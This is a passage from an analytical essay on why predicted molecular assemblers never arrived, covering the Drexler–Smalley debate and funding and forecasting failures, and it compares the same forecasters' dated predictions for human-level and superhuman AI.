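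CBN's apparatus clearly makes bonds by positioning molecules. It is programmable to the extent that the researchers choose a pattern in advance and can change it later. But it can only add carbon pairs to silicon and remove hydrogen or silicon atoms. It is nowhere near making its own parts. Chemists synthesise the tool molecules conventionally, and each one can deliver only one carbon pair before the operator has to move to another. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026), a favourable account, also describes it as falling short of a molecular assembler.

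A looser definition of an assembler would change the verdict for at least one forecaster. CBN has built something close to the machine that Smalley thought possible in 1997. If that is all he meant by an assembler when he gave the date 2000, his prediction came true about 25 years late.

### Machines that work in solution

Tips handle one molecule at a time, whereas chemists can make trillions of molecules at once in a test tube. In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, in which he mixed a single strand of virus DNA about 7,000 letters long with about 200 short strands, each designed to stick to particular places on the long one. When he heated and cooled the mixture, the short strands pulled the long one into a shape he had drawn. One such shape was a smiling face a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, and a single drop held billions of copies.

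DNA origami is programmable because a new set of short strands gives a new shape. But the strands find their places by random motion, and they hold together through many weak attractions instead of new covalent bonds. The finished shape can't make more DNA. Other researchers have since built moving machines from DNA. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group made a DNA walker that passed three stations. Each station could either add a gold particle or not, so there were eight possible products. This was a miniature assembly line, but the walker only collected ready-made parts.

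David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester came closer to controlling reactions. In 2013 the group made a molecular ring that travels along a thread, picks up three amino acids in the order they sit on it, and joins them into a short chain. The chemists set the order when they make the thread, so a different product requires a different machine. In 2017 the group built a molecule with an arm that swings its cargo between two reactive sites. The chemists could make any of four versions of the same product by choosing the arm's position at each of two steps. The versions differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. This machine is programmable and steers reactions by position, but it can make only four products and can't make any part of itself.

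Drexler's own proposal, in 1981, was to design new proteins and then use protein machines to build machines from harder materials. The first step has worked, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, including some with shapes unknown in nature. Nobody has managed the second step.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now funding work in that direction through its *Universal Fabricators* programme, which has £50 million and 11 teams trying to use proteins as tools for assembling inorganic and composite materials. The intended products include optical fibres, selective membranes and magnetic crystals. ARIA (2026) notes in its call for proposals that most protein engineers today design only drugs and enzymes. The programme is a funded plan, so it doesn't count as something built. Even if it fully succeeds, it will produce proteins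 that direct the growth of useful materials, which is still some way from a machine that builds to arbitrary instructions and makes its own parts.

### The ribosome

The ribosome, Drexler's starting point, comes closest to passing. It can be programmed with a new strand of RNA to make a new protein. It holds the end of the growing chain beside the next amino acid so that a bond forms between them, and biochemists attribute much of its speed to this positioning. Random motion brings the amino acids to the ribosome, but the process is mechanical from then on.

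A ribosome alone can't make all of its own parts, but a whole cell can. The ribosome can make all of the fifty-odd proteins it contains, but more than half its weight is RNA, which a separate enzyme copies from DNA. Ribosomes make that enzyme too, because it is a protein.

It is harder to decide whether a ribosome's range of products is wide enough. It can make more different proteins than there are atoms in the universe, but not a silicon chip, a diamond or sugar. If proteins alone counted as a wide range, assemblers would have existed for billions of years, and Drexler would have had nothing left to predict. His forecasts were new because he expected machines to do for hard materials, and for most of chemistry, what ribosomes do for proteins.

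Every living cell contains ribosomes, which are programmable machines that guide molecules into place and take part in their own reproduction. Their existence rules out the objection that such machines are impossible. It is still unknown how far the method can extend to materials other than proteins and conditions other than warm water.

| Candidate | Programmable? | Makes bonds by positioning? | Wide range? | Makes its own parts? |
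|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's xenon atoms, 1989 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single silicon atoms, 2003 and 2008 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Oak Ridge's molecules, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| CBN's carbon structures, 2026 | Yes, within a few operations | Yes | No | No |
| DNA origami | Yes | No | Many shapes, one material | No |
| Leigh's molecular machines | Four products at most | Partly | No | No |
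| Designed proteins | A new protein for each task | Some enzymes do | Not yet | Not without a cell |
| Ribosome | Yes | Yes, once molecules arrive | Proteins only | Its proteins but not its RNA |

No human-made candidate clearly meets more than two of the four conditions. The predictions of an assembler by 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2025 therefore failed by a wide margin, and so did the more confident ranges that ended in 2020. Researchers have worked with microscope tips for more than three decades, but the largest carbon pattern CBN has reported contains 18 atoms, and nothing anyone has built shows progress towards making its own parts.

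### What nanoscale science produced instead

Outside this line of work, nanoscale science has done very well. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* lists three successes. Quantum dots are crystals 1 to 10 nanometres across whose colour depends on their size. Television makers use them to improve screens, and the scientists who discovered them shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lipid nanoparticles are tiny capsules of fat that carry the RNA in Covid vaccines into cells. Computer chips now have features small enough for quantum effects to matter. BetaKit's *Q&A* with Andrew Myles, who directs research at a nanotechnology centre in Edmonton, adds sunscreen, tennis rackets, lubricants and bandages.

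None of these products required anyone to guide individual molecules into place. Chemists grow quantum dots in a flask and control their size by adjusting the temperature, ingredients and reaction time. Lipid nanoparticles form by themselves when manufacturers mix the ingredients under the right conditions. In both cases the maker sets the conditions and the molecules arrange themselves by diffusion, the method mechanosynthesis was supposed to replace.

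Chip factories can put billions of parts exactly where a designer wants them, but they leave the position of any single atom to chance. They project a pattern of light onto a wafer, then etch or coat huge numbers of atoms together. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a newer machine, the Nanofabricator Pro, which lays down extremely thin films only where they are needed and can work with more than 450 types of material. It meets the conditions on programming and arguably on range, which no microscope tip does. Despite its name, it deposits films and doesn't position single molecules, and a conventional manufacturer builds it.

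The essay concludes that nanotechnology succeeded but the vision that popularized it failed. That is fair to the field, but it doesn't vindicate the forecasters, who predicted cheap, general-purpose manufacturing by machines that make more machines. Better televisions and vaccines are not early or partial versions of that.

### Late or never?

A technology that misses its forecast date may be late or impossible, and the more one trusted the date, the stronger the evidence that it is impossible. Suppose two readers in 1995 each thought there was a 20% chance that assemblers could never work. One trusted the forecasters and gave assemblers, if possible, a 90% chance of arriving by 2026. The other expected slow progress and put that chance at 30%. When 2026 comes without an assembler, the first reader should raise the probability of "never" from 20% to 71% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)), and the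 second only to 26% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7)). The miss is even weaker evidence of impossibility if hardly anyone was trying to build an assembler.

More recent assessments are much more cautious than the forecasts of the 1990s. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found little agreement on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, or on how or when it would be developed. Ben Snodin, who spent some months studying the subject, put the chance of advanced nanotechnology within a couple of decades at 1–2%, provided that transformative AI does not come first. He called this estimate, published in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), a wild guess. In 1999 Yudkowsky had given 95% for a period of similar length.

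In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal investigated the version of molecular manufacturing that Freitas and Merkle had promoted, which uses machines built from diamond-like material. The small experimental effort behind it had stalled. CBN's results make the field look less stalled than it did then, although short carbon chains on silicon are not diamond. They are a reason to go somewhat above Snodin's figure, but probably not far, because they concern the condition that researchers had already met in 2003. No one has yet achieved the range of products or built the machine that makes its own parts.

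In an online argument about whether Drexler is still worth reading, a critic listed what Drexler had reportedly expected in 1995 to see within about thirty years: full assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. A defender replied that if all of this happened in the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong only by a factor of two, which would be mostly a success for a forecast of such enormous changes. The defender thought it quite plausible that it would all happen in that time, and more likely still within sixty years.

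The factor of two is right for a thirty-year forecast, but Drexler's dates for the assembler itself were shorter. If one arrives in 2056, it will have taken 61 years instead of the 20 he allowed in 1995, or about three times as long. It will have taken more than four times as long as the 15 years he mentioned to Gore in 1992. The reply also depends on assemblers arriving at all, which is in dispute. Someone could have made the same defence in 2015 by pointing to 2035, and could make it again in 2056. Scaling Snodin's guess in proportion gives roughly a 2–3% chance that assemblers arrive within thirty years without help from transformative AI, so the defence relies on an outcome that is unlikely by his estimate.

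It is still reasonable to value a forecaster for being right about what is possible, even if the timing is wrong. If assemblers do appear by 2056, Drexler will have been right about what is possible when a Nobel laureate in chemistry said he was wrong, and few people will care that he was decades early. The critic answered that Drexler's arguments about the shape of the future had been highly persuasive and badly wrong, and that this had done too little to reduce his authority. The critic promised to eat a hat if more than one of the listed things happened in the next thirty years. That bet is safer than it sounds, because the arrival of assemblers alone would not lose it.

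## Why did assemblers not arrive on schedule?

Smalley believed that nobody had built an assembler because it was impossible. Drexler blamed the delay on that belief, which he said discouraged governments from funding the work. Another possible reason is that nobody would buy a half-finished assembler, so no early product could fund the next step. The dates may also have been wrong from the start, since a forecaster who knows only that a machine is possible has no basis for predicting when it will be built. Most of these explanations can be true at once.

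### Impossible, or only hard?

Simson Garfinkel objected before Smalley did. His *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) made the case under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". He complained that people were already debating whether the technology would solve the world's problems or add to them, while nobody had criticised the science.

Smalley's argument about fat and sticky fingers became the best-known form of the objection. *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (MIT Technology Review, 1999) reports that he assumed a robot doing chemistry would have to control the motion of every atom around the reaction, so it would need many fingers.

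Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that his assemblers had never had such fingers and would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. Chemical & Engineering News printed the letter that December, along with three more that he and Smalley exchanged. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters.

In his answer, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this left Drexler with a problem. Enzymes work in water, so a machine that used them couldn't make anything that water destroys. Living things make wood and bone, but they can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like chemistry without water, he was relying on something chemists had failed to find for centuries, and Smalley asked him to describe it.

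Drexler described a factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together. The machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were due to react. The atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine would not have to hold each atom separately. It could line up two molecules so that they collided in the right position more than a trillion times a second. Drexler expected each device, with well-chosen reactants, to complete millions of steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or make something else.

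Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites experiments from 1984 in which enzymes worked in organic solvents, and notes that some work on vapours with no liquid present. But these enzymes are still far from being dry machines that build with diamond.

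His remark about the short list has held up better. CBN's experiments show that the list isn't empty, but it is still short 23 years after the exchange. In 2003, neither man could have settled how long the list is, because hardly anyone had done the experiments needed to find out.

Drexler's supporters thought he had won the debate with Smalley. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) reported that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had concluded that Smalley failed to show why the technology could not work. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he laid out his ideas rigorously. Even if both were right, that would mean only that nobody had proved assemblers impossible, and they could still have been ten years away or a hundred.

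The British physicist Richard Jones raises a separate difficulty. Very small parts shake constantly with heat, and their surfaces cling to one another. If a part is held by a spring of stiffness k, heat typically moves it by √(k_BT/k), where k_BT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the part strays by about 0.02 nanometres, which is well within the precision of about 0.1 nanometres that Drexler's design needs. If the support is a hundred times softer, the part strays by 0.2 nanometres. That is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, so the tool may react with the wrong atom.

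Surfaces become more troublesome as parts shrink. A cube 10 nanometres wide has a million times as much surface for its volume as a cube one centimetre wide. Living cells use heat to bring their molecules together and sticky surfaces to hold them in place, but Drexler's machines have to resist both. He proposed stiff parts working in a vacuum, so thermal motion rules out most materials but not his design. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal's sceptical investigation, similarly argues that almost no materials would be strong enough to support the machinery that nanofactory designers have in mind.

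This is a problem for Drexler's plan to start with proteins, which are soft, and use them to build harder machines. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted anyone could get from soft systems to hard ones. He also thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is difficult. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who preferred to start with microscope tips, expected molecular manufacturing to work with only a limited range of materials. Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed found some form of it plausible in principle, but had doubts about how much it could make and how anyone would develop it.

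### The National Research Council's verdict

In 2003 Congress asked for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices. That wording did not cover Drexler's proposal, because in self-assembly molecules arrange themselves rather than being positioned by machines. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, held a workshop in 2005 and concluded that self-assembly could be used this way. It then chose to consider the broader question of whether factories could build complex systems with molecular precision.

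*A Matter of Size* (National Research Council, 2006) explains why self-assembly alone would not be enough. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a serious one rises with the number of parts. Drexler's early assembler design contained about a billion atoms. If one placement in a million went wrong, each copy would contain about a thousand errors. At the error rate he later assumed in *Nanosystems*, one in 10¹⁵, only about one copy in a million would contain any error. The promised economics therefore depend heavily on the error rate, which nobody had measured.

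The committee found Drexler's ideas hard to evaluate because, although his arguments used accepted science, experiments had not demonstrated many of the key steps. The tools for building his structures did not exist, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. A year after Treder's confident forecast, the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems, or the best line of research for reaching them.

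The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket and to modern studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky's calculations were sound, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years after he published them. The calculations for space elevators are also sound, but nobody has built one and one may never be built.

Open Philanthropy notes that the review committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. The committee also recommended funding experiments to connect his models to laboratory work, and Drexler calls these recommendations favourable. But it declined to treat his calculations as a basis for prediction, and the dated forecasts depended on using them that way.

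### Nobody ran the programme

Drexler told Smalley that molecular manufacturing needed a coordinated engineering effort, in which people designed parts to work together, and could not come from "a collection of uncoordinated science projects". He said that progress in the United States had suffered from the illusion that the goal was infeasible. He develops his complaint about the National Nanotechnology Initiative in *Radical Abundance* (2013), and in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024) he still describes the word "nanotechnology" as "hijacked" by nanomaterials research.

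In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall, who gave 2010 as his date in the Wired survey, blames public funding for holding back science in general. He argues that when a large new fund appears, established researchers compete for it and may find it easier to discredit a rival approach than to make progress with their own.

Politicians seem to have expected something closer to Drexler's vision than the research they funded. When President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The New Atlantis reported that lawmakers discussing the industry had molecular manufacturing in mind, while a leading business advocate of nanotechnology had much more modest aims. The Foresight Institute reported that none of the two dozen presentations at the initiative's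 2003 conference discussed molecular manufacturing, and that the amount allocated directly to it was "nil".

Smalley had reasons beyond chemistry for opposing Drexler. He had campaigned for a national research programme and feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against it. In his last letter he described reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he said Drexler's circle had "scared our children". The Foresight Institute says the programme also funded Smalley's own research. These interests may explain why he argued so fiercely, but they don't make his chemistry wrong.

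*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* gives about $45 billion, the figure usually mentioned, as the highest estimate of the initiative's total funding since 2001. The National Research Council explains that the initiative coordinates federal agencies' research and does not itself award grants, so this money was not a single fund from which assemblers were excluded. Some of it would probably have gone to chemistry, materials and electronics even without the nanotechnology label.

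Timing is another problem for Drexler's explanation, because the initiative can't have caused the lack of progress between 1986 and 2000, when Smalley's predicted date arrived. Drexler also hadn't pursued the usual sources of money. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reports that he joked to a conference in November 1998 that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he hadn't applied for any.

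A sound idea might have found other funders, since the amounts involved were not enormous. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. A rich enthusiast or a small country could afford that $15 million a year, which was 1% of the initiative's 2015 budget. Yet in 2013 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to the subject, had an income of $2,194.

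One rich enthusiast, James Von Ehr, did try, by founding Zyvex. On an undated page, Zyvex Labs still describes true molecular nanotechnology as close, but says it will take "years". CBN later found backers too. Funders were scarce, but the work they did pay for has not come close to producing an assembler.

A good idea can also fail to attract money for reasons unrelated to its merits. Drexler advised a cryonics organisation, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, and called the absence of cryonics from US health policy a "national disgrace". MIT Technology Review wrote that such associations had damaged his institute's standing with mainstream researchers. A cautious official might have declined to fund the work without looking at the calculations. The absence of other funders is therefore only weak evidence against the idea.

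Protein design is a better test of whether lack of money was the main obstacle. It was the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, and drug companies had good reasons to pay for it whatever they thought of assemblers. If money was the main problem, this step should have gone reasonably well. Drexler writes that it took "40 years of disappointing progress" before deep learning removed the obstacle to protein design, and that several more generations of materials and devices are still to come. Designing proteins for drugs isn't the same as designing parts for a machine, so a dedicated programme might have been faster. But the one stage that had plenty of support took far longer than the fifteen years he once suggested for the whole route.

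The lack of a programme also excuses only some of the forecasts. Drexler's answer to Gore assumed generous support, and in 2015 he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told Open Philanthropy that a powerful version of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Nobody met those conditions, so the technology's absence in 2025 doesn't refute these forecasts. Yudkowsky and Treder attached no such condition to their dates, so they were also predicting that the work would be funded.

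### Nothing to sell along the way

The National Research Council's review describes a chip industry that could easily pay for its next step. In 2006 chipmakers were producing circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide, equipping factories for 65 nanometres, and developing processes for 45 and 32. Customers wanted each new generation of chips, and the income helped pay for smaller ones. Hard disks followed a similar course in the 1990s, when manufacturers used magnetic films only a few atoms thick to store more data.

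An assembler has to reach a much higher standard before anyone would buy one for what it makes. In 1999, MIT Technology Review quoted an estimate that building a single computer chip atom by atom with a scanning tunnelling microscope would take about 1,000 years. A machine a hundred times faster would still take ten years, which is too slow for anyone to want the chip. The product becomes cheap only once the machine can copy itself or work alongside billions of others, so most of the commercial reward comes at the end of development.

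Private investors are badly suited to such projects, even sound ones. If an investor wants a return of 20% a year, a project that pays out after thirty years has to pay about 38 times as much as one that pays out after ten (1.2²⁰), before any allowance for the greater risk of failure. *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, a post about an open-source design program that Drexler launched, suggests that convincing venture capitalists would take at least the outline of a path to commercial nanotechnology by the early 2030s.

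Intermediate products would also have shown which designs failed, because customers would have returned the ones that didn't work. In 1999 the Yale researcher Mark Reed complained that there had been "no experimental verification for any of Drexler's ideas". Drexler's supporters had elegant computer models of gears and pumps but no clear plan for building them. A flaw in a simulated gear may go unnoticed for decades if few chemists read the paper. The Foresight Institute argued that any major error in the basic research would by now be well known, but hardly any laboratories had tried to use the designs.

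Some projects succeed without anything to sell. The Foresight Institute compared molecular manufacturing to the Moon landings, but the US government paid for those, and its engineers could test rockets in flight long before one had to carry people to the Moon. If a government had funded assemblers in the same way, the lack of products would have mattered less, provided that someone could test the parts separately.

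Drexler's protein route is the strongest objection to this explanation, because it did yield useful drugs and enzymes, and companies made a great deal of money from them. But profits from one product fund the next step toward assemblers only if the next product also lies in that direction. Success with one drug gives a company a reason to design another, but little reason to design a protein that builds machines out of ceramic. So the route had useful products near its start but not further along.

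### From a possibility to a date

The remaining explanation concerns the forecasts, since even a correct argument that assemblers are possible does not show when they will arrive. A date depends on how much has to improve and how fast it is improving. Drexler's supporters often argued that assemblers broke no law of physics and required no new science. MIT Technology Review published the claim that "theoretical analyses make it clear" people should be able to rearrange atoms one by one. The Foresight Institute said that the work would take trial and error but no scientific breakthroughs.

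IBM's researchers in 1989 worked about two billion times too slowly for Drexler's assembler, so their speed would have had to double about 31 times. Doubling every year would have reached his figure in 2020, every two years in 2051, and every five years in 2144. The laws of physics allow all three. Only a record of past improvement could have helped a forecaster choose between them, and nobody in the 1990s had a useful one. In 2026, Oak Ridge's AI system still worked at about the same pace as IBM's researchers had in 1989.

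Yudkowsky came closer than most to using a measured trend. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 1999 passage in which he discussed a graph of the smallest size that could be manipulated. The graph pointed to about 2035, but he preferred his own guess of 2010 at the latest, which cut the wait from 36 years to 11.

Yudkowsky was right that the graph had a problem. By its measure, people had reached the scale of atoms in 1989, but ten years later they still had no assembler. The sensible conclusion was that building one depended less on size than on how many kinds of bond people could make, how reliably and how fast. Yudkowsky had no trend for any of these, so he should have become less certain about the date. Instead he became more confident and moved it earlier.

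He replaced the trend with an argument about possibility, the hundred kilobytes of information from the future. Such a file may well exist, but the number of possible files of that size has about 240,000 digits. Knowing that one of them would work is almost no help in predicting how long people will take to find it.

Other people who extrapolated the shrinking of electronics also got later dates. In a December 2001 post to the Extropians' mailing list, Robert Bradbury used chipmakers' plans to estimate that devices would reach atomic scale between 2030 and 2035. He soon revised this to about 2029 based on newer plans. The National Research Council calculated in 2006 that industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years. Eight halvings would shrink 90 nanometres to about 0.35, roughly the size of an atom. At the faster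 rate that Kurzweil gave Congress, the same reduction would take about 32 years, until 2038.

None of these dates has passed. They aren't assembler forecasts, because a factory that could etch lines one atom wide would still not build in three dimensions or make its own parts. The committee also warned that silicon transistors stop working near that size, which might remove the reason to continue. Still, a forecaster who followed the trend would have been less wrong so far than one who relied instead on a feeling that the technology was close.

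A measured rate can also mislead if the forecaster applies it to the wrong thing. In April 2003, Kurzweil gave Congress a forecast for the 2020s about the size of devices, which is what his rate measured. That December, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) rejected Smalley's objections and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. The trend in device size supported only the first prediction, though both were for the same decade.

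Drexler is less to blame than his followers for turning the claim that assemblers were possible into a prediction of when they would arrive, since he had warned against this in 1986. In his open letter to Smalley, he quoted Smalley's own earlier remark that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler meant to embarrass Smalley, but the point about underestimating time applies equally to Drexler.

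Enthusiasm probably made the forecasts too early. People who expected assemblers within their working lives had more reason to join the field, promote it and name a year than people who expected them in 2150. Bad reasoning about dates can't explain why assemblers don't exist. It also can't explain by itself why the forecasts were too early, because a guess that isn't based on a measured rate could as easily be too late.

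### Which explanations fit together?

If assemblers are impossible, the missing programme made no difference, because it would have failed. If they are only very hard to build, the other explanations reinforce one another. A difficult first stage delays the first product, which deters investors, and without their money few people do the experiments that would show how difficult the later stages are. Forecasters could have been wrong about the dates in either case.

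The evidence favours great difficulty over impossibility. Protein design was slow despite ample funding, and CBN has shown that at least a few of the necessary reactions work. Lack of money probably added to the delay but is unlikely to account for most of it. In 2006 the National Research Council recommended experiments that would have helped to separate difficulty from neglect, yet Open Philanthropy still found no focused effort nine years later.

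The explanations lead to different expectations about other technologies.

| Explanation | Where to expect a similar delay | Where not to expect one |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is impossible or very hard | Nobody has shown that the basic operations work together outside a calculation | Working versions exist and improve |
| Nobody ran the programme | The money goes to easier work with a similar name | Large, well-funded teams pursue the goal itself |
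| No useful intermediate products | Almost all the value comes at the end | Each version earns money and reveals faults, and the next lies in the same direction |
| A possibility became a date | The forecaster has no measured rate, or measures something other than what the forecast is about | The measured quantity is close to the predicted one, and the trend has held for some time |

Forecasts for a technology can be bad even when it has none of the first three problems. Engineers may have working machines, ample money and paying customers, while a forecaster uses a reliable trend in one ability to predict the date of something quite different. Conversely, someone who names a year for poor reasons may be right if the work happens to go quickly.

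## How accurate were the same people about AI?

Yudkowsky, Hall and Kurzweil gave dates for both molecular manufacturing and AI. Drexler expected both as well. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cites him as agreeing that superhuman intelligences would be available in the near future, but gives no year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs with them, although he is not known for an assembler date. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) argued that if Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was feasible, almost everything else would become possible, including superhuman AI. Because this nanotechnology seemed to break no known law of physics, Bostrom thought the only problem left was how to make the first nanomachines without other nanomachines, which is still unsolved 29 years later.

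These people read and helped one another. When Bostrom wrote about the arrival of AI, he thanked Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, all regulars on the Extropians' mailing list. Nanotech Now, a nanotechnology website, pointed readers to Vinge's essay, a talk by Kurzweil at an Extropian conference, and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to build a superhuman AI.

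Some of today's forecasters have ties to this circle. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, won a prize from the Singularity Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, published his earlier forecasts on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started. Neither is known for predicting when assemblers would arrive. Most of the AI researchers who answer surveys have no evident connection with the circle, so their answers provide a comparison group, which the assembler forecasts never had.

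### Dates from before deep learning

Open Philanthropy warns that people who forecast "human-level AI" may have been predicting radically different things. It adds that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last job, it will probably be far better than people at many others. A forecast counts here as missed if its date has passed without the event its author described, and as open if its date is still to come. An open forecast counts as roughly on course if forecasters outside the circle now expect something similar at about the same time.

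In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four possible routes: an intelligent computer, a network that "wakes up", people closely linked to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range has four years left. Vinge (2010) stood by that range in *The Technological Singularity*.

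He based his forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work. Most of the assembler forecasters did not describe a sign that would show they were wrong. Supercomputers kept improving through that decade, so the sign he described did not appear then.

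Vinge quotes a forecast by the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He meant a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. He allowed 35 years and 61 have passed, which gives a lateness ratio of 1.7, almost the same as for Drexler's 1995 assembler date. Good made his forecast two decades before *Engines of Creation*, so people were setting premature dates for AI before nanotechnology enthusiasts did.

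Moravec had agreed with Drexler that assemblers were less than fifty years away. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn from experience by 2020, robots that rehearse their actions in a simulated world by 2030, and robots that reason like people by 2040. He expected the first generation to spread quickly through factories, warehouses and offices and become cheap enough for some households. That had not happened by 2010 or by 2020.

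The computing power Moravec expected did arrive, but without the ability he thought would come with it. He thought the first generation needed 1,000 million instructions a second. By his own figures, personal computers went from 10 million in 1993 to more than 100 million in 1997, and at that rate they would have reached 1,000 million in about 2001. He also put fluent language and general reasoning in the last generation, after housework, but chatbots came first. His order is odd, because he observed in the same essay that reasoning is much easier for machines than seeing and moving.

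In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. He defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He began by estimating the brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 synapses carrying 100 five-bit signals a second. Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina, whose processing engineers could already imitate.

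The fastest computer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Speed would have to double about six times to reach Moravec's figure and sixteen times to reach the higher one. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected computers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. An IBM machine passed Moravec's figure by 2005.

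Bostrom was less successful with software, though he backed roughly the right kind of machine. He made what he called "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He also thought that backpropagation, which trains artificial neural networks by passing errors backwards through them, worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable connections.

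In 2008 Bostrom added that he had only meant to present the case for 2033, and that he gave it a probability below 50%. His 2003 paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans* was similarly careful, arguing that human-level AI "might well appear within the next half century". Neither date has arrived, and neither forecast will count for much against him if it fails.

Bostrom also responded to the objection that AI researchers had been wrong before. He argued that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had worked with computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, so their failure was weak evidence of what researchers could do with computers as powerful as a human brain. This excuse relied on hardware figures that anyone could check.

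Kurzweil has long given 2029 as the year a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expects the singularity, when machine intelligence would transform civilisation, in 2045. Both predictions are still open. Whether he is right about 2029 may depend on the test's rules, since fooling a casual judge for five minutes is much easier than fooling a determined expert for hours.

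### Yudkowsky's two sets of dates

Yudkowsky's AI dates came from the same messages as his nanotechnology dates. In January 1999, he wrote in *Major Technologies* that one way or another it should "all be over" by 2025, or by 2040 at the latest. He thought the best hope was a "seed AI", an AI that could improve itself, and the most likely killers were runaway self-copying nanomachines and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of them.

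In March, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for seed AI and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He put humanity's chance of surviving at no more than 30%. The unverified claim about a "greater than 70% chance" of nanotechnology by 2015 probably comes from this estimate. If so, somebody turned his estimate of the chance of disaster into an estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive.

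In September, Yudkowsky explained that the 2020 figure was based on how long he thought AI researchers would take "to think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". Such a date depends on the forecaster's opinion of his rivals and himself, and nobody can check those opinions against a trend.

By October 2000 the Singularity Institute was publishing a best guess that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though it said this depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later said he had started from a private guess of 2008 to 2015 and widened it at both ends until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside the range, but even the wider range ended too soon. Measured to 2026, the forecast of 2010 has a lateness ratio of 2.6, close to the 2.5 for his 1999 forecast of nanotechnology in the same year.

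Some people around Yudkowsky were less confident. In October 2000 another member of the Extropians' list told him it was foolish to set a date for an explosion of intelligence. The member said it might come by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow, and that overconfident dates had already made AI research look like a joke to outsiders. A few months later, in *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) put the event 20 to 140 years away, depending on which expert one asked.

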